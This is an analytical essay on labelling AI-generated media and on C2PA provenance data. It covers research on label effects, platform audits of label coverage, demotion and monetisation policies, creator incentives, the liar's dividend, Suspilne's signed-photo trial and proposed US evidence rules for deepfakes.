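Labels on text also lower trust in true content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants were skeptical because they assumed that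 an AI had written the headlines with no human supervision. "AI-generated" can reasonably suggest that, but the label would lower trust just as much in a headline that a newsroom drafted with AI and had an editor check.

In a spring 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, half from correct information and half from debunked rumours. Some posts had a red notice at the top stating that a check had detected the content as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and made the false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that many Chinese readers think of AI as objective, which could lend authority to a rumour that sounds factual.

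A simpler possible explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own reading. The researchers had picked correct posts that earlier readers found credible and false posts that they found doubtful, so this uncertainty would push both sets of ratings towards the middle. On either explanation, the notice made it harder to tell good health advice from bad. American and British readers of headlines showed no such reversal, so the effect may depend on the country, the subject or the wording.

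### What a missing label is worth

How much a reader can learn from a missing label depends on label coverage, the share of content needing a label that has one. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, 300 of them AI-made, and the platform never labels a post as AI-made when it isn't. At 33% coverage, 99 of the AI posts are labelled and 201 are not. Adding the 700 posts made without AI gives 901 unlabelled posts, so an unlabelled post has a 22% chance of being AI-made. That chance falls to 14% (117 in 817) at 61% coverage and 2% (15 in 715) at 95%.

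If *p* is the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* is the coverage, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The table gives the result for feeds with different shares of AI posts.

| Label coverage | 10% of posts AI-made | 30% of posts AI-made | 60% of posts AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 33% | 7% | 22% | 50% |
| 61% | 4% | 14% | 37% |
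| 95% | Under 1% | 2% | 7% |

In the feed where 30% of posts are AI-made, labelling a third of the AI posts barely changes how likely an unlabelled post is to be AI-made. A reader who took a missing label to mean "not AI" would be wrong more than one time in five, and about one time in seven even at 61% coverage. At the same coverage, a missing label is also weaker evidence that a post is human-made when AI content is more common. If a platform kept labelling 61% of AI posts while their share of the feed grew from 10 to 60%, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made would rise from 4 to 37%.

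These figures assume that AI posts escape labels at random, but people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid them. Suppose that 270 of the 300 AI posts are harmless and labeled, while the other 30 are deliberate fakes whose makers have removed every mark. Labels then cover 90% of AI posts. Before a reader checks for a label, the chance that a given post is one of the fakes is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the reader finds no label, the chance rises to 30 in 730, or 4.1%. The missing label correctly indicates that the post is probably not AI-made, but it also makes a deliberate AI fake slightly more likely.

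Many readers care more about whether a post is true than about whether AI made it. An AI label is evidence that a claim is false only if AI accounts for a larger share of false posts than of all posts. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, of which 300 are AI-made and labelled and 100 are false. If AI made a quarter of the false posts, close to its share of the false content that Full Fact checks, then 25 of the 300 labelled posts would be false (8%), compared with 75 of the 700 unlabelled ones (11%). A reader who treated the label as a warning would be slightly worse off than one who ignored it. Fact-checkers don't pick posts at random, and AI may be more common among false pictures than among false claims in general, so labelled posts could in fact be more likely to be false, but readers can't know that from the label alone.

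A missing credential is stronger evidence that a video is fake when more genuine videos carry one. Suppose that one in 20 videos that claim to come from a government department is fake, and that the department signs 30% of its real ones. The chance that an unsigned video is fake is then about 7%, slightly above the 5% for all such videos. If the department signed 99% of its videos and the signatures survived sharing, the chance would be 84%, and viewers would be right to distrust an unsigned video. During a trial that covers only some official content, the government can reasonably tell people that a valid credential is a good sign, but it shouldn't yet tell them to distrust videos without one.

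The usual advice to look for the label should also explain what a missing label means. A label on a picture is a good reason not to treat the picture as a record of an event, though the event may still have happened. A missing label is little reassurance unless coverage is nearly complete, and none about people who set out to deceive. This advice is hard to follow while scrolling, because readers have to use a label when they see one and conclude almost nothing when they don't.

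Platforms could instead mark both kinds of content, so that a post with no mark would be of unknown origin. In fact-checking research by Pennycook and colleagues, adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines removed the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for pictures, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which depends on C2PA data. But such labels can also mislead readers. Trattner and colleagues' participants extended their trust from a photograph to the outlet, and readers might come to suspect genuine pictures if software had removed their provenance records. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that an AI label does not mean a claim is true or false, but nobody in their survey received that explanation before judging the posts, so the survey doesn't show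 whether it would stop readers from interpreting the label that way.

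## What platforms can do with provenance data

Platforms can use provenance data even if nobody reads the labels. When someone uploads a video, the platform's software can check for a signed record or watermark indicating that an AI generator made it, then send the result to the systems that rank posts, distribute advertising money and detect spam.

In October 2025 Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only "for internal purposes". Companies publish much more about the labels they display than about these internal uses, so there is far better evidence about labels.

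### Automatic labelling

Labelling is the best-documented use. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube now add AI labels automatically. X doesn't publish its method, but the other three recognise the output of their own AI tools and look for standard marks in files made elsewhere. In May 2026 YouTube added its own detection system, which labels realistic AI video that the creator has not declared. According to TechRound, a creator can correct a wrong label unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA data showing that AI generated all of it. These exceptions make sense because a signed record is usually better evidence than a detector's estimate.

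TikTok has marked more than 3 billion videos as AI-made, using Content Credentials, creators' own labels and watermarks, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many AI videos it missed, so the total doesn't show what share of AI videos TikTok labels. Measuring that share requires an independent review of a sample of posts.

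In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Bram Rijsbosch, Luka Bekavac and colleagues did this for all four platforms. In late August 2026 they searched each one from fresh accounts, using 15 keywords on subjects where deception could do public harm, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "madewithai". They collected 10,722 posts with an image or video. They examined a random 500 by hand, 125 from each platform, and identified the deepfakes using the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines. Roughly, a deepfake had to look like a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could.

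They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the public-harm keywords. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels, counting labels that creators added themselves. With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 49%. Labels were much more common on posts from the AI keywords, probably because people who tag a post "madewithai" rarely want to hide that they used AI.

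The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few had far more views than the rest. These figures cover the 59 deepfakes with available view counts, both labelled and unlabelled. The sample also came from the platforms' recommendations, which favour popular posts.

Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the best fakes. If those are labelled less often, coverage is below 33%. However, five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried a platform's AI label. Some of these labels may be mistakes, but software that reads a mark can also identify a fake that experts cannot recognise by eye.

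On 21 September they tested the software directly. They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from an empty account. YouTube accepts only video, so there were 59 uploads in all. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of them (61%). Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable mark, and the other two came from one company, Luma. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that had a mark, leaving about a third without a label. TikTok reads C2PA records and is on the coalition's steering committee, but it labelled neither of two OpenAI files whose C2PA records a public checking tool could verify.

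Indicator had run similar tests earlier. In October 2025 it published 516 AI posts on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
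|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The two tests used different files, so most of the differences could come from the choice of AI tools. Instagram's improvement is probably real, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose output it had mostly missed in March. But five files is a small sample, and Indicator found that the result could depend on the device used to upload a file.

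Platforms sometimes fail to recognise AI images because of how AI companies mark them. Meta's image generator wrote its mark in a photo-metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for news media, and did not add Content Credentials. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of these images in March, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

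Platforms also destroy marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts wherever the platform allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, though YouTube did so for some. Platforms have ordinary reasons to remove metadata, which takes up space and can reveal where a user took a picture. But when someone downloads a labelled video from Instagram and posts it on X, X may find no mark to act on.

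### Ranking and removal

A provenance mark could have the most effect if platforms used it in ranking, because a post that a platform stops recommending loses most of its audience. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) that from July it would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of public videos. Videos that people have edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible. Snap has not said how it recognises wholly AI-generated videos, and concedes that no detection system is perfect.

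LinkedIn says it has cut views of what it classes as "AI slop" by 40%, according to TechSpot, but it relies on classifiers and reports from members. That is a judgement about quality, so a dull post by a person could lose views too. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that YouTube has promised the opposite of Snap's policy, and a label will not lower a video's ranking or reduce its advertising revenue.

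A platform could also let its users choose whether to hide AI content. Pinterest has a control for seeing less of it, and DeviantArt has a similar setting. AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it* reports that the technology site The Verge asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned such filters, and none made a commitment. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a research prototype that lets viewers blur only the parts of a picture that the creator has declared as AI-made. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers have tried it.

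The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and file the explanations in a public database, which might show how platforms treat AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's filings from January 2025 to September 2026 were tagged "synthetic media", and that 99.97% of those were for removals or demotions.

In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) counted 153.1 million tagged filings across all platforms between September 2023 and April 2026. About 85% were removals, 12% were demotions and less than 1% were labels. Facebook filed 118 million of them. In 98% of cases, the platform acted on its own initiative, without a user complaint.

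The database shows that platforms often remove and demote synthetic material. It doesn't show that they do this instead of labelling it, or how often a provenance mark prompted them to. The tag describes the content, not the reason for the decision, so an AI image that Instagram removed for nudity or fraud could count. The database also misses most labelling. It holds 1.42 million tagged filings about labels, while TikTok alone says it has marked 3 billion videos, and TikTok does not seem to use the tag. TikTok's figure is worldwide, but that can hardly explain a gap of that size. Sekwenz adds that the database counts filings, not separate posts.

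### Advertising revenue

X provides the clearest documented case of a mark leading to a penalty. On 3 March 2026, while fake footage of the war with Iran was spreading, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a rule for creators who receive a share of X's advertising revenue. Creators who post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it is AI-generated lose that income for 90 days, and a further violation ends it permanently. A Community Note from X's users can trigger the penalty, as can metadata or other signals from AI tools. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reports that the videos stay up.

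Such rules are still unusual. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published policies of 40 large platforms as they stood in spring 2025. Eighteen had rules about disclosing or labelling AI content, and six limited what people could earn from it.

### Spam, copies and counts

Platforms already remove many spam and impostor accounts, mostly without provenance data. TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments within a few months. Platforms can detect an automated account by its behaviour, whether or not AI wrote its comments. Sometimes outsiders detect the abuse. YouTube banned six channels and stopped paying four others after Indicator exposed a trade in videos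 of invented court verdicts.

Provenance marks could also help platforms find spam accounts. One watermarked video is no evidence of spam, but an account that uploads 300 a day, all from the same generator, is probably automated. TikTok plans to test tools that look for AI accounts spreading spam about politics, health and money, though it hasn't said that they will read marks. YouTube depends on complaints to catch impersonation. According to CCStartup (2026), any adult has been able to ask it to remove a deepfake of their face since 16 May 2026. A platform could also check whether a video posted under a ministry's name carries the ministry's signature.

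Platforms routinely match copies of known child abuse images and copyrighted works. The same technique could repair much of the damage done when provenance marks are stripped from videos. When a platform reads a mark in the original upload, it could store a fingerprint of the video and then label every later copy, even those without the mark. This remains a proposal for AI labels. Platforms would also need to handle compilations carefully, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments in longer videos that were otherwise genuine.

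Platforms could also use marks to count AI content, as outsiders already do with labels. In the full set of 10,722 posts, 34% of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. The AI keywords inflate these shares, which fall to 19%, 11%, 5% and 1% for the public-harm keywords alone.

The share of posts labelled as AI depends on both how much AI content there is and how much of it the platform labels. If AI content made up a steady 20% of a feed while the platform went from labelling 30% of it to labelling 60%, the labelled share would double from 6% to 12%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that labelled AI posts had doubled. YouTube's labelled share rose sharply for videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, just after the company introduced its new detection system. Better detection, more AI video or both could explain the rise.

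Filtering training data is the use with the least public evidence. Companies that train AI models on posts have a reason to leave out machine-made ones, because a model trained mostly on the output of earlier models tends to lose the rarer patterns in human work. In 2011, Google researchers proposed a watermark for machine translations, which would let a company recognise its own output when it later gathered text from the web. A watermark suits this task because a false match discards only one post among billions, though unmarked AI content would still get through.

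### What a label costs the person who posts

Many labels exist only because creators disclose their use of AI. In the September audit, creators supplied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so coverage depends partly on whether they have enough incentive to disclose.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 696 people looked at Instagram profiles. The content was identical, but the label described it as made by a person, enhanced with AI or generated by AI. Both AI labels lowered emotional engagement and people's willingness to like or share. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that for posts meant to stir feelings, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement fell by about 46 percentage points with the "generated" label and 24 with the "enhanced"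 one. For informative posts, it fell by 27 and 13 points, respectively.

These large effects come from people who were looking at labelled profiles for a study. The penalty seems to be much smaller on a real platform. Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully analysed 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes, and combined engagement was 7% lower, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Creators chose which posts to disclose, so the TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop, but experiments by the same researchers support that explanation. People assumed that creators who used AI had put in less effort, and felt less connected to them. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed hard to use.

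Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. This need not contradict Carney and colleagues, because likes vary so much from post to post that a gap of 7% is hard to detect without a very large sample.

The evidence on advertising is mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, drawing on eight studies, including data from Meta, found that disclosing AI lowered the click rate on advertisements by 2.23 percentage points. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosure lowered the click rate by about 31.5%. The first figure is in percentage points and the second is a relative decline, so comparing them requires knowing the original click rate.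 A drop of 2.23 points would be about a third of a 7% click rate, but only about a ninth of a 20% rate. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video advertisements and found no decline in any measure of performance.

Creators can fear the label without knowing these numbers. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a producer of finance posts for an Instagram magazine who left small AI edits undisclosed, worried that viewers would take the whole post for AI and scroll past. Platforms also earn money from engagement. Michael Wessel, who co-wrote the paper on the Instagram experiments, thinks many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook, citing Meta figures that show about 0.006% of users interact with its AI labels.

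Suppose disclosing AI use reduces a post's engagement by 7%, and the platform detects and labels 61% of undisclosed AI posts, as in the September uploads. A creator who doesn't disclose then loses 0.61 × 7%, or about 4.3%, on average, so without a further penalty, not disclosing is always the better choice. Under X's rule, someone who posts once a day would save 7% of a day's income by hiding the AI use but risk losing 90 days' income. Hiding it would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below 0.07 / 90, or about one in 1,300.

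That deterrent is weaker than it looks, because a fake war video earns more by passing as real than the 7% suggests. If the deception brought in ten extra days' income, hiding it would be profitable whenever the risk of being caught was below 10 in 90, or 11%. The rule also doesn't deter people who post for a government or a cause and don't need X's money.

### One deepfake, two routes

Once a platform has identified a deepfake, it can label the post or show it to fewer people. In the illustrative comparison below, only the number of views and the strength of the label come from studies.

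Suppose a deepfake would reach 160,000 viewers, the median in the September audit, and one viewer in five would believe it. Suppose also that an AI label prevents one mistaken belief in six, as it did for false claims with AI pictures in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, and that demotion cuts the remaining audience by 80%.

| What the platform does | Viewers | Viewers who believe the fake |
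|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160,000 | 32,000 |
| Labels it at upload | 160,000 | 26,700 |
| Demotes it at upload | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| Demotes it after half the views | 96,000 | 19,200 |
| Labels and demotes it at upload | 32,000 | 5,300 |

A label that corrects a sixth of mistaken viewers does as much good as a demotion that cuts the audience by a sixth. A better label would narrow the gap between labeling and demotion. If it removed 63% of the fake's influence, as the specific warning did in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, about 11,800 people would believe the fake. But demotion also works on people who would never have noticed a label. Speed matters too, because a fact-check or a Community Note usually arrives after much of the audience has seen the fake.

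Demotion hurts harmless posts more than labelling does. Suppose that ten AI posts carry marks, that each would reach 160,000 people, and that only one is deceptive. Demoting all ten prevents 25,600 false beliefs and takes 128,000 views from each of the nine harmless posts, or 45 lost views for every false belief prevented. If half the posts were deceptive, the ratio would fall to five. Labelling the harmless posts would reduce their likes by perhaps 7%.

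Demoting posts because they are AI-generated is therefore easiest to defend where harmless AI content is rare. X's rule covers only videos of armed conflict, where realistic AI-generated videos are seldom harmless. On other subjects, a platform could use the provenance mark to choose which posts a person should check, then demote only the misleading ones.

### Objections to acting on origin

The calculation assumed that harmless and deceptive posts keep their marks equally often, which is unlikely. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000 AI posts, 100 of them deceptive, and that 90% of the harmless posts keep their marks but only 10% of the deceptive ones do. Demoting every marked post would affect 810 harmless posts and 10 deceptive ones, leaving 90 deceptive posts untouched. It would also give harmless creators a reason to strip their marks, and the platform and any investigators who later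 needed to trace a file would then lose that data.

Some of the creators who lose out would be people who couldn't do the work without AI. Viewers interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* particularly valued AI that lets someone make a film with very little money. The advertising industry makes a related argument about labels. According to MediaPost's *IAB*, the Interactive Advertising Bureau accepts the loss of clicks where AI use could mislead consumers, but objects to labels on advertisements that deceive nobody. The bureau's members have an interest in fewer labels, but the distinction is sound, and it matters even more for demotion, which hurts creators more than labels do.

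Origin is also a poor guide to harm because much deception involves no AI. 404 Media describes how, for about a decade, people shared the same three clips from Arma 3, a realistic military video game, whenever a new war began, and how the government of Pakistan once did so too. X's rule on AI war videos would not cover a clip from the game or a genuine video of an older war. A platform that focused on demoting AI content might do less about both.

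The harder objection is to the power platforms have over creators. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms define AI-generated content. TikTok includes anything that AI has modified, while the art site Pixiv requires AI to have done all or most of the work, so a drawing retouched with AI could count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv. Gao and colleagues also found no way to appeal against the limits on earnings. Meta and YouTube have both labelled human-made posts as AI by mistake. As a caution, Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's older COVID-19 warning labels, in which 37.3% of the videos that researchers examined by hand carried a warning although their information was harmless. Creators can at least see a label and complain about it, but they may never find out why a video has stopped reaching people.

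Outsiders also can't easily check whether a platform has demoted a post. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts by automated browsing because the data that platforms offer to researchers leaves out AI labels, and they would have had no way to see a demotion. Feeds have always ranked posts by criteria that nobody outside the company can inspect, and Snap deserves some credit for announcing its rule. But a rule against AI video is easier to justify to the public than most ranking changes, and a company could use it to favour its own products. In its announcement, Snap lists edits with Snapchat's AI tools as acceptable but doesn't say what happens to a video edited with a competitor's.

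Better appeals would help, though they would not protect everyone. YouTube lets creators correct its detector's guesses but not a label based on C2PA data showing full AI generation. That is reasonable as long as the data is accurate. In a "reversal" attack, somebody could add an AI mark to a witness's genuine video of a police beating and upload the result, and YouTube would not let anyone correct the label. The witness could still prove the video genuine with the original file, but only if somebody were willing to examine it.

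## What investigators, newsrooms and courts can do with provenance data

The witness to the police beating needs one person, perhaps a reporter, a prosecutor or an internal investigator, to check the original file. If the recording proves genuine, everyone else learns of it through a news story, a criminal charge or a verdict. Provenance can still serve this forensic purpose when most viewers ignore labels, because the check doesn't depend on those viewers.

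Ordinary users can also examine content. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a study of five years of posts on X that had received Community Notes. Other users mentioned AI in 11% of the notes, while the people who posted mentioned it in the captions of only 1% of the posts.

### Showing that a file is fake, and showing that it is genuine

Public detectors help show that a file is AI-made. Since November 2025, anybody has been able to upload a picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it contains a SynthID watermark. OpenAI also has a public detection tool. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a picture of him between two US agents spread on social media. WIRED journalists checked it with Google's tool, which found the watermark. Readers who doubted them could repeat the check, which they can't do with an expert's opinion that the lighting looks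 wrong.

The positive watermark test established that a Google model had made or altered the picture. The picture was therefore not a record of Maduro's arrest, though he was in custody. Google puts its watermark in photographs that people change with some of its AI editing tools, so a genuine photograph with a replaced sky could also test positive.

A negative result from a detector is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose an editor thinks a video from a stranger has a 50% chance of being fake. Suppose also that 40% of fakes come from tools with a public detector and still carry their marks, that the detector finds 90% of those, and that it wrongly flags one genuine video in a thousand. A positive result raises the chance that the video is fake to 99.7%, but a negative one only lowers it to 39%. If forgers avoid these tools and only 5% of fakes carry a mark, a negative result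 only lowers it to 49%.

The editor could run more detectors, since each company's tool looks mainly for the company's own marks. But if ten detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine files and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 1%, so a hit from only one of the ten should be checked further.

A missing signature doesn't show that the video is fake either. If 2% of genuine videos from strangers arrive with a camera's signature intact, its absence raises the editor's estimate that the video is fake only from 50% to 50.5%. To show that the video is genuine, she needs evidence such as a valid record signed at capture or the original file from the phone. She can also match the buildings to satellite pictures and look for other footage of the same event, as newsrooms did long before C2PA.

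When an examiner has only a copy from social media, it is usually easier to prove that a file is fake than that it is genuine, because the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools look for tend to survive uploading, while signed records seldom do. Rijsbosch and colleagues think people are increasingly unable to tell AI generation from other advanced techniques by eye.

### Who believes a denial

Proof that a recording is genuine matters most when somebody has a reason to deny it. In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by claiming that real recordings are fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers resisted questions about recorded statements by Elon Musk on the ground that the recordings might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, which would have let any famous person disown their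 public statements.

The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. Some of these denials suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician across party lines. *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, Williamson's summary for a network of political researchers, points out that the false denial worked better than an apology or silence.

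Politicians' denials largely failed when the evidence was a video, and they didn't lower people's general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate what a politician gained from a denial.

The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues published it in 2023, before anyone could make a convincing video of a politician from a text prompt, so "it's a deepfake" was a less plausible excuse than it is now. The nearest thing to a later test is a small experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, in which a general reminder that deepfakes exist removed about 28% of the influence of a genuine recorded confession. This suggests that doubt about video has become easier to raise, but nobody in the experiment denied anything, so it doesn't show how much a guilty politician would gain by doing so.

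Signed originals should help most with an editor or judge who is willing to examine the file. The public will rarely do so, but may read a fact-check that relies on the signature. A fact-check wiped out the gain in Schiff and colleagues' experiment, so such fact-checks could protect a politician's accusers even if no voter ever opens a C2PA record.

When a politician responds to a damaging recording by casting doubt on whether recordings can be trusted, a signature gives people a specific reason to believe this one, even if they distrust recordings in general. It does little against a politician who rallies supporters against his enemies, because those supporters can accept that the recording is real and still resent whoever released it or say that it lacks context.

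Signatures also do little for written reports, where the liar's dividend was largest. A newspaper's signature on an article doesn't show that its sources told the truth. Signing mainly helps video, which was already harder to dismiss as fake. It can also make genuine unsigned recordings easier to challenge, since a politician filmed on an old phone can ask why the file has no credentials. Editors and judges need to know how common such recordings are to see that missing credentials don't show a recording is fake.

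### Ukraine's public broadcaster

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, introduced a trial version of Content Credentials on its website in 2026. Readers can open a picture's record by clicking a "cr" mark. The BBC's international charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA and for services to transfer and process the photographs securely. A certificate company supplied two kinds of certificate for free. One is used to sign the data about a picture's origin and edits, and the other identifies Suspilne as its publisher. The broadcaster started with photographs and plans to add audio and video.

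Suspilne's most persuasive stated reason is that people can quickly distinguish its original material from synthetic content during a war in which the other side uses manipulated media. Suppose a clip with Suspilne's logo appears on Telegram, and an editor in Warsaw has an hour to decide whether to use it. If the clip has Suspilne's valid signature, she can confirm who published it without waiting for a reply from Kyiv. If it has no signature, she still has to ask, because reposting may have removed it.

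Suspilne also hopes to strengthen its audience's trust. Viktoriia Murovana, who oversees its audiovisual content, described the project as partly about "responsible relations with the audience". The experiment by Trattner and colleagues somewhat supports that hope, though it also showed that readers extend trust from a picture to things the credential doesn't cover. A developer on the project said users shouldn't need to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image, but trust in what the image shows still depends on Suspilne's editors.

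BBC Media Action adds that the system supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. That is the weakest reason, because the Act's requirement to mark content concerns AI-generated output and these cameras take ordinary photographs. CEETV's *BBC* (2026), a trade news report, uses the phrase "nutrition label", which is a fair comparison because a list of ingredients helps people who want to check them but doesn't certify that the meal is good.

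The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU) listed Dmytro Khilchenko, Suspilne's managing board member for production and technology, as a speaker at its Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a report on the summit for the Japanese news site ITmedia, 小寺 (2026) presents Suspilne's decision as a response to the real purpose of disinformation in the war. 小寺 argues that C2PA's role has reversed, because people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, but fakes now look flawless and the task is to sign what is real.

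An expert interviewed for *Новою метою дезінформації стала «когнітивна ерозія»*, a report by Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, offers a possible explanation for this change. The expert says hostile campaigns increasingly aim at "cognitive erosion", roughly the wearing down of people's ability to judge what they see, rather than at convincing them of anything in particular. If so, exposing fakes one at a time is a poor defence, because each exposure also reminds people that footage may be fake and can make them doubt genuine footage, whereas a signature gives them a reason to believe something.

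However, two cameras cover very little of a war, and much of the important footage comes from soldiers and civilians with phones. Tim Murphy, an engineer who helped Suspilne, became interested in provenance after seeing newsrooms check such videos by hand, and Suspilne's cameras don't remove that work. Provenance data is spreading faster in professional material. Broadcasters already receive a growing number of still photographs with C2PA data, according to the ITmedia report. For video, Sony released the first camcorder that signs its footage in 2025. Adobe Premiere can preserve the record, but the specialised editing programs that many newsrooms use can't. Broadcasters' servers and encoders need to support it too.

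小寺 therefore recommends that broadcasters measure how many credentials survive their own production process and buy only equipment that supports C2PA. Two news agencies are working on the same problem. Priestley (2026) reports in *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* that Reuters and Sony have shown a system that carries the provenance record through editing, packaging and distribution while an event is still unfolding. Agence France-Presse expects to finish a video trial in early 2027. 久遠 (2026) reports in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* that one of the agency's executives wants watermarks on all content, whether or not AI made it.

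### A recording in an American court

Suppose the police officer goes on trial in a US federal court and prosecutors offer the bystander's video. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what they say it is. Normally the bystander testifies that she filmed it and that it shows what she saw. For footage from an unattended security camera, prosecutors can show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902 also lets a qualified person certify in writing that a machine produced a record, or that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. The judge lets the jury see the video, and the jury decides whether to believe it.

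A signed C2PA record suits these rules well, since it already contains a hash and describes the device. But the rules don't mention C2PA, so a party would probably need someone to explain it and to answer questions about the signing device. A good cross-examiner would ask whether the device was faulty, as some Nikon cameras were.

The low bar made sense when convincing forgeries were hard to make. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, published a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for recordings that generative AI may have fabricated. It has two steps:

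1. The party that calls an item a deepfake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it.
2. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

In the police case, the officer's lawyer couldn't force an inquiry just by calling the video a deepfake. Pointing out that it has no signature should fail too, because most genuine recordings have none. A positive result from Google's detector might be enough. The prosecutors would then face the higher standard, and the bystander's word would ordinarily no longer meet it because, the committee explains, a witness may sincerely believe that a fake is genuine. The original file or a signature made at capture could then decide whether the jury sees the video.

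The committee also considered the liar's dividend, which a lawyer might exploit by telling jurors that nobody can believe any video now, instead of claiming that a particular one is fake. The committee thinks judges can already stop this, and cites two cases. In 2019 an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had no evidence that anybody had faked the messages in his case. In 2021 a New York court set aside a verdict after a defence lawyer baselessly claimed that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges can therefore limit this tactic without provenance technology, but nobody can do the same when a politician uses it in a statement to the press.

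The draft isn't in force. The committee decided to hold it in reserve because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. In a survey of federal trial and bankruptcy judges, only 15 reported having done so. In one case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California state judge dismissed a housing lawsuit in September 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The judge recognized it from the witness's blurred face and repeated twitches.

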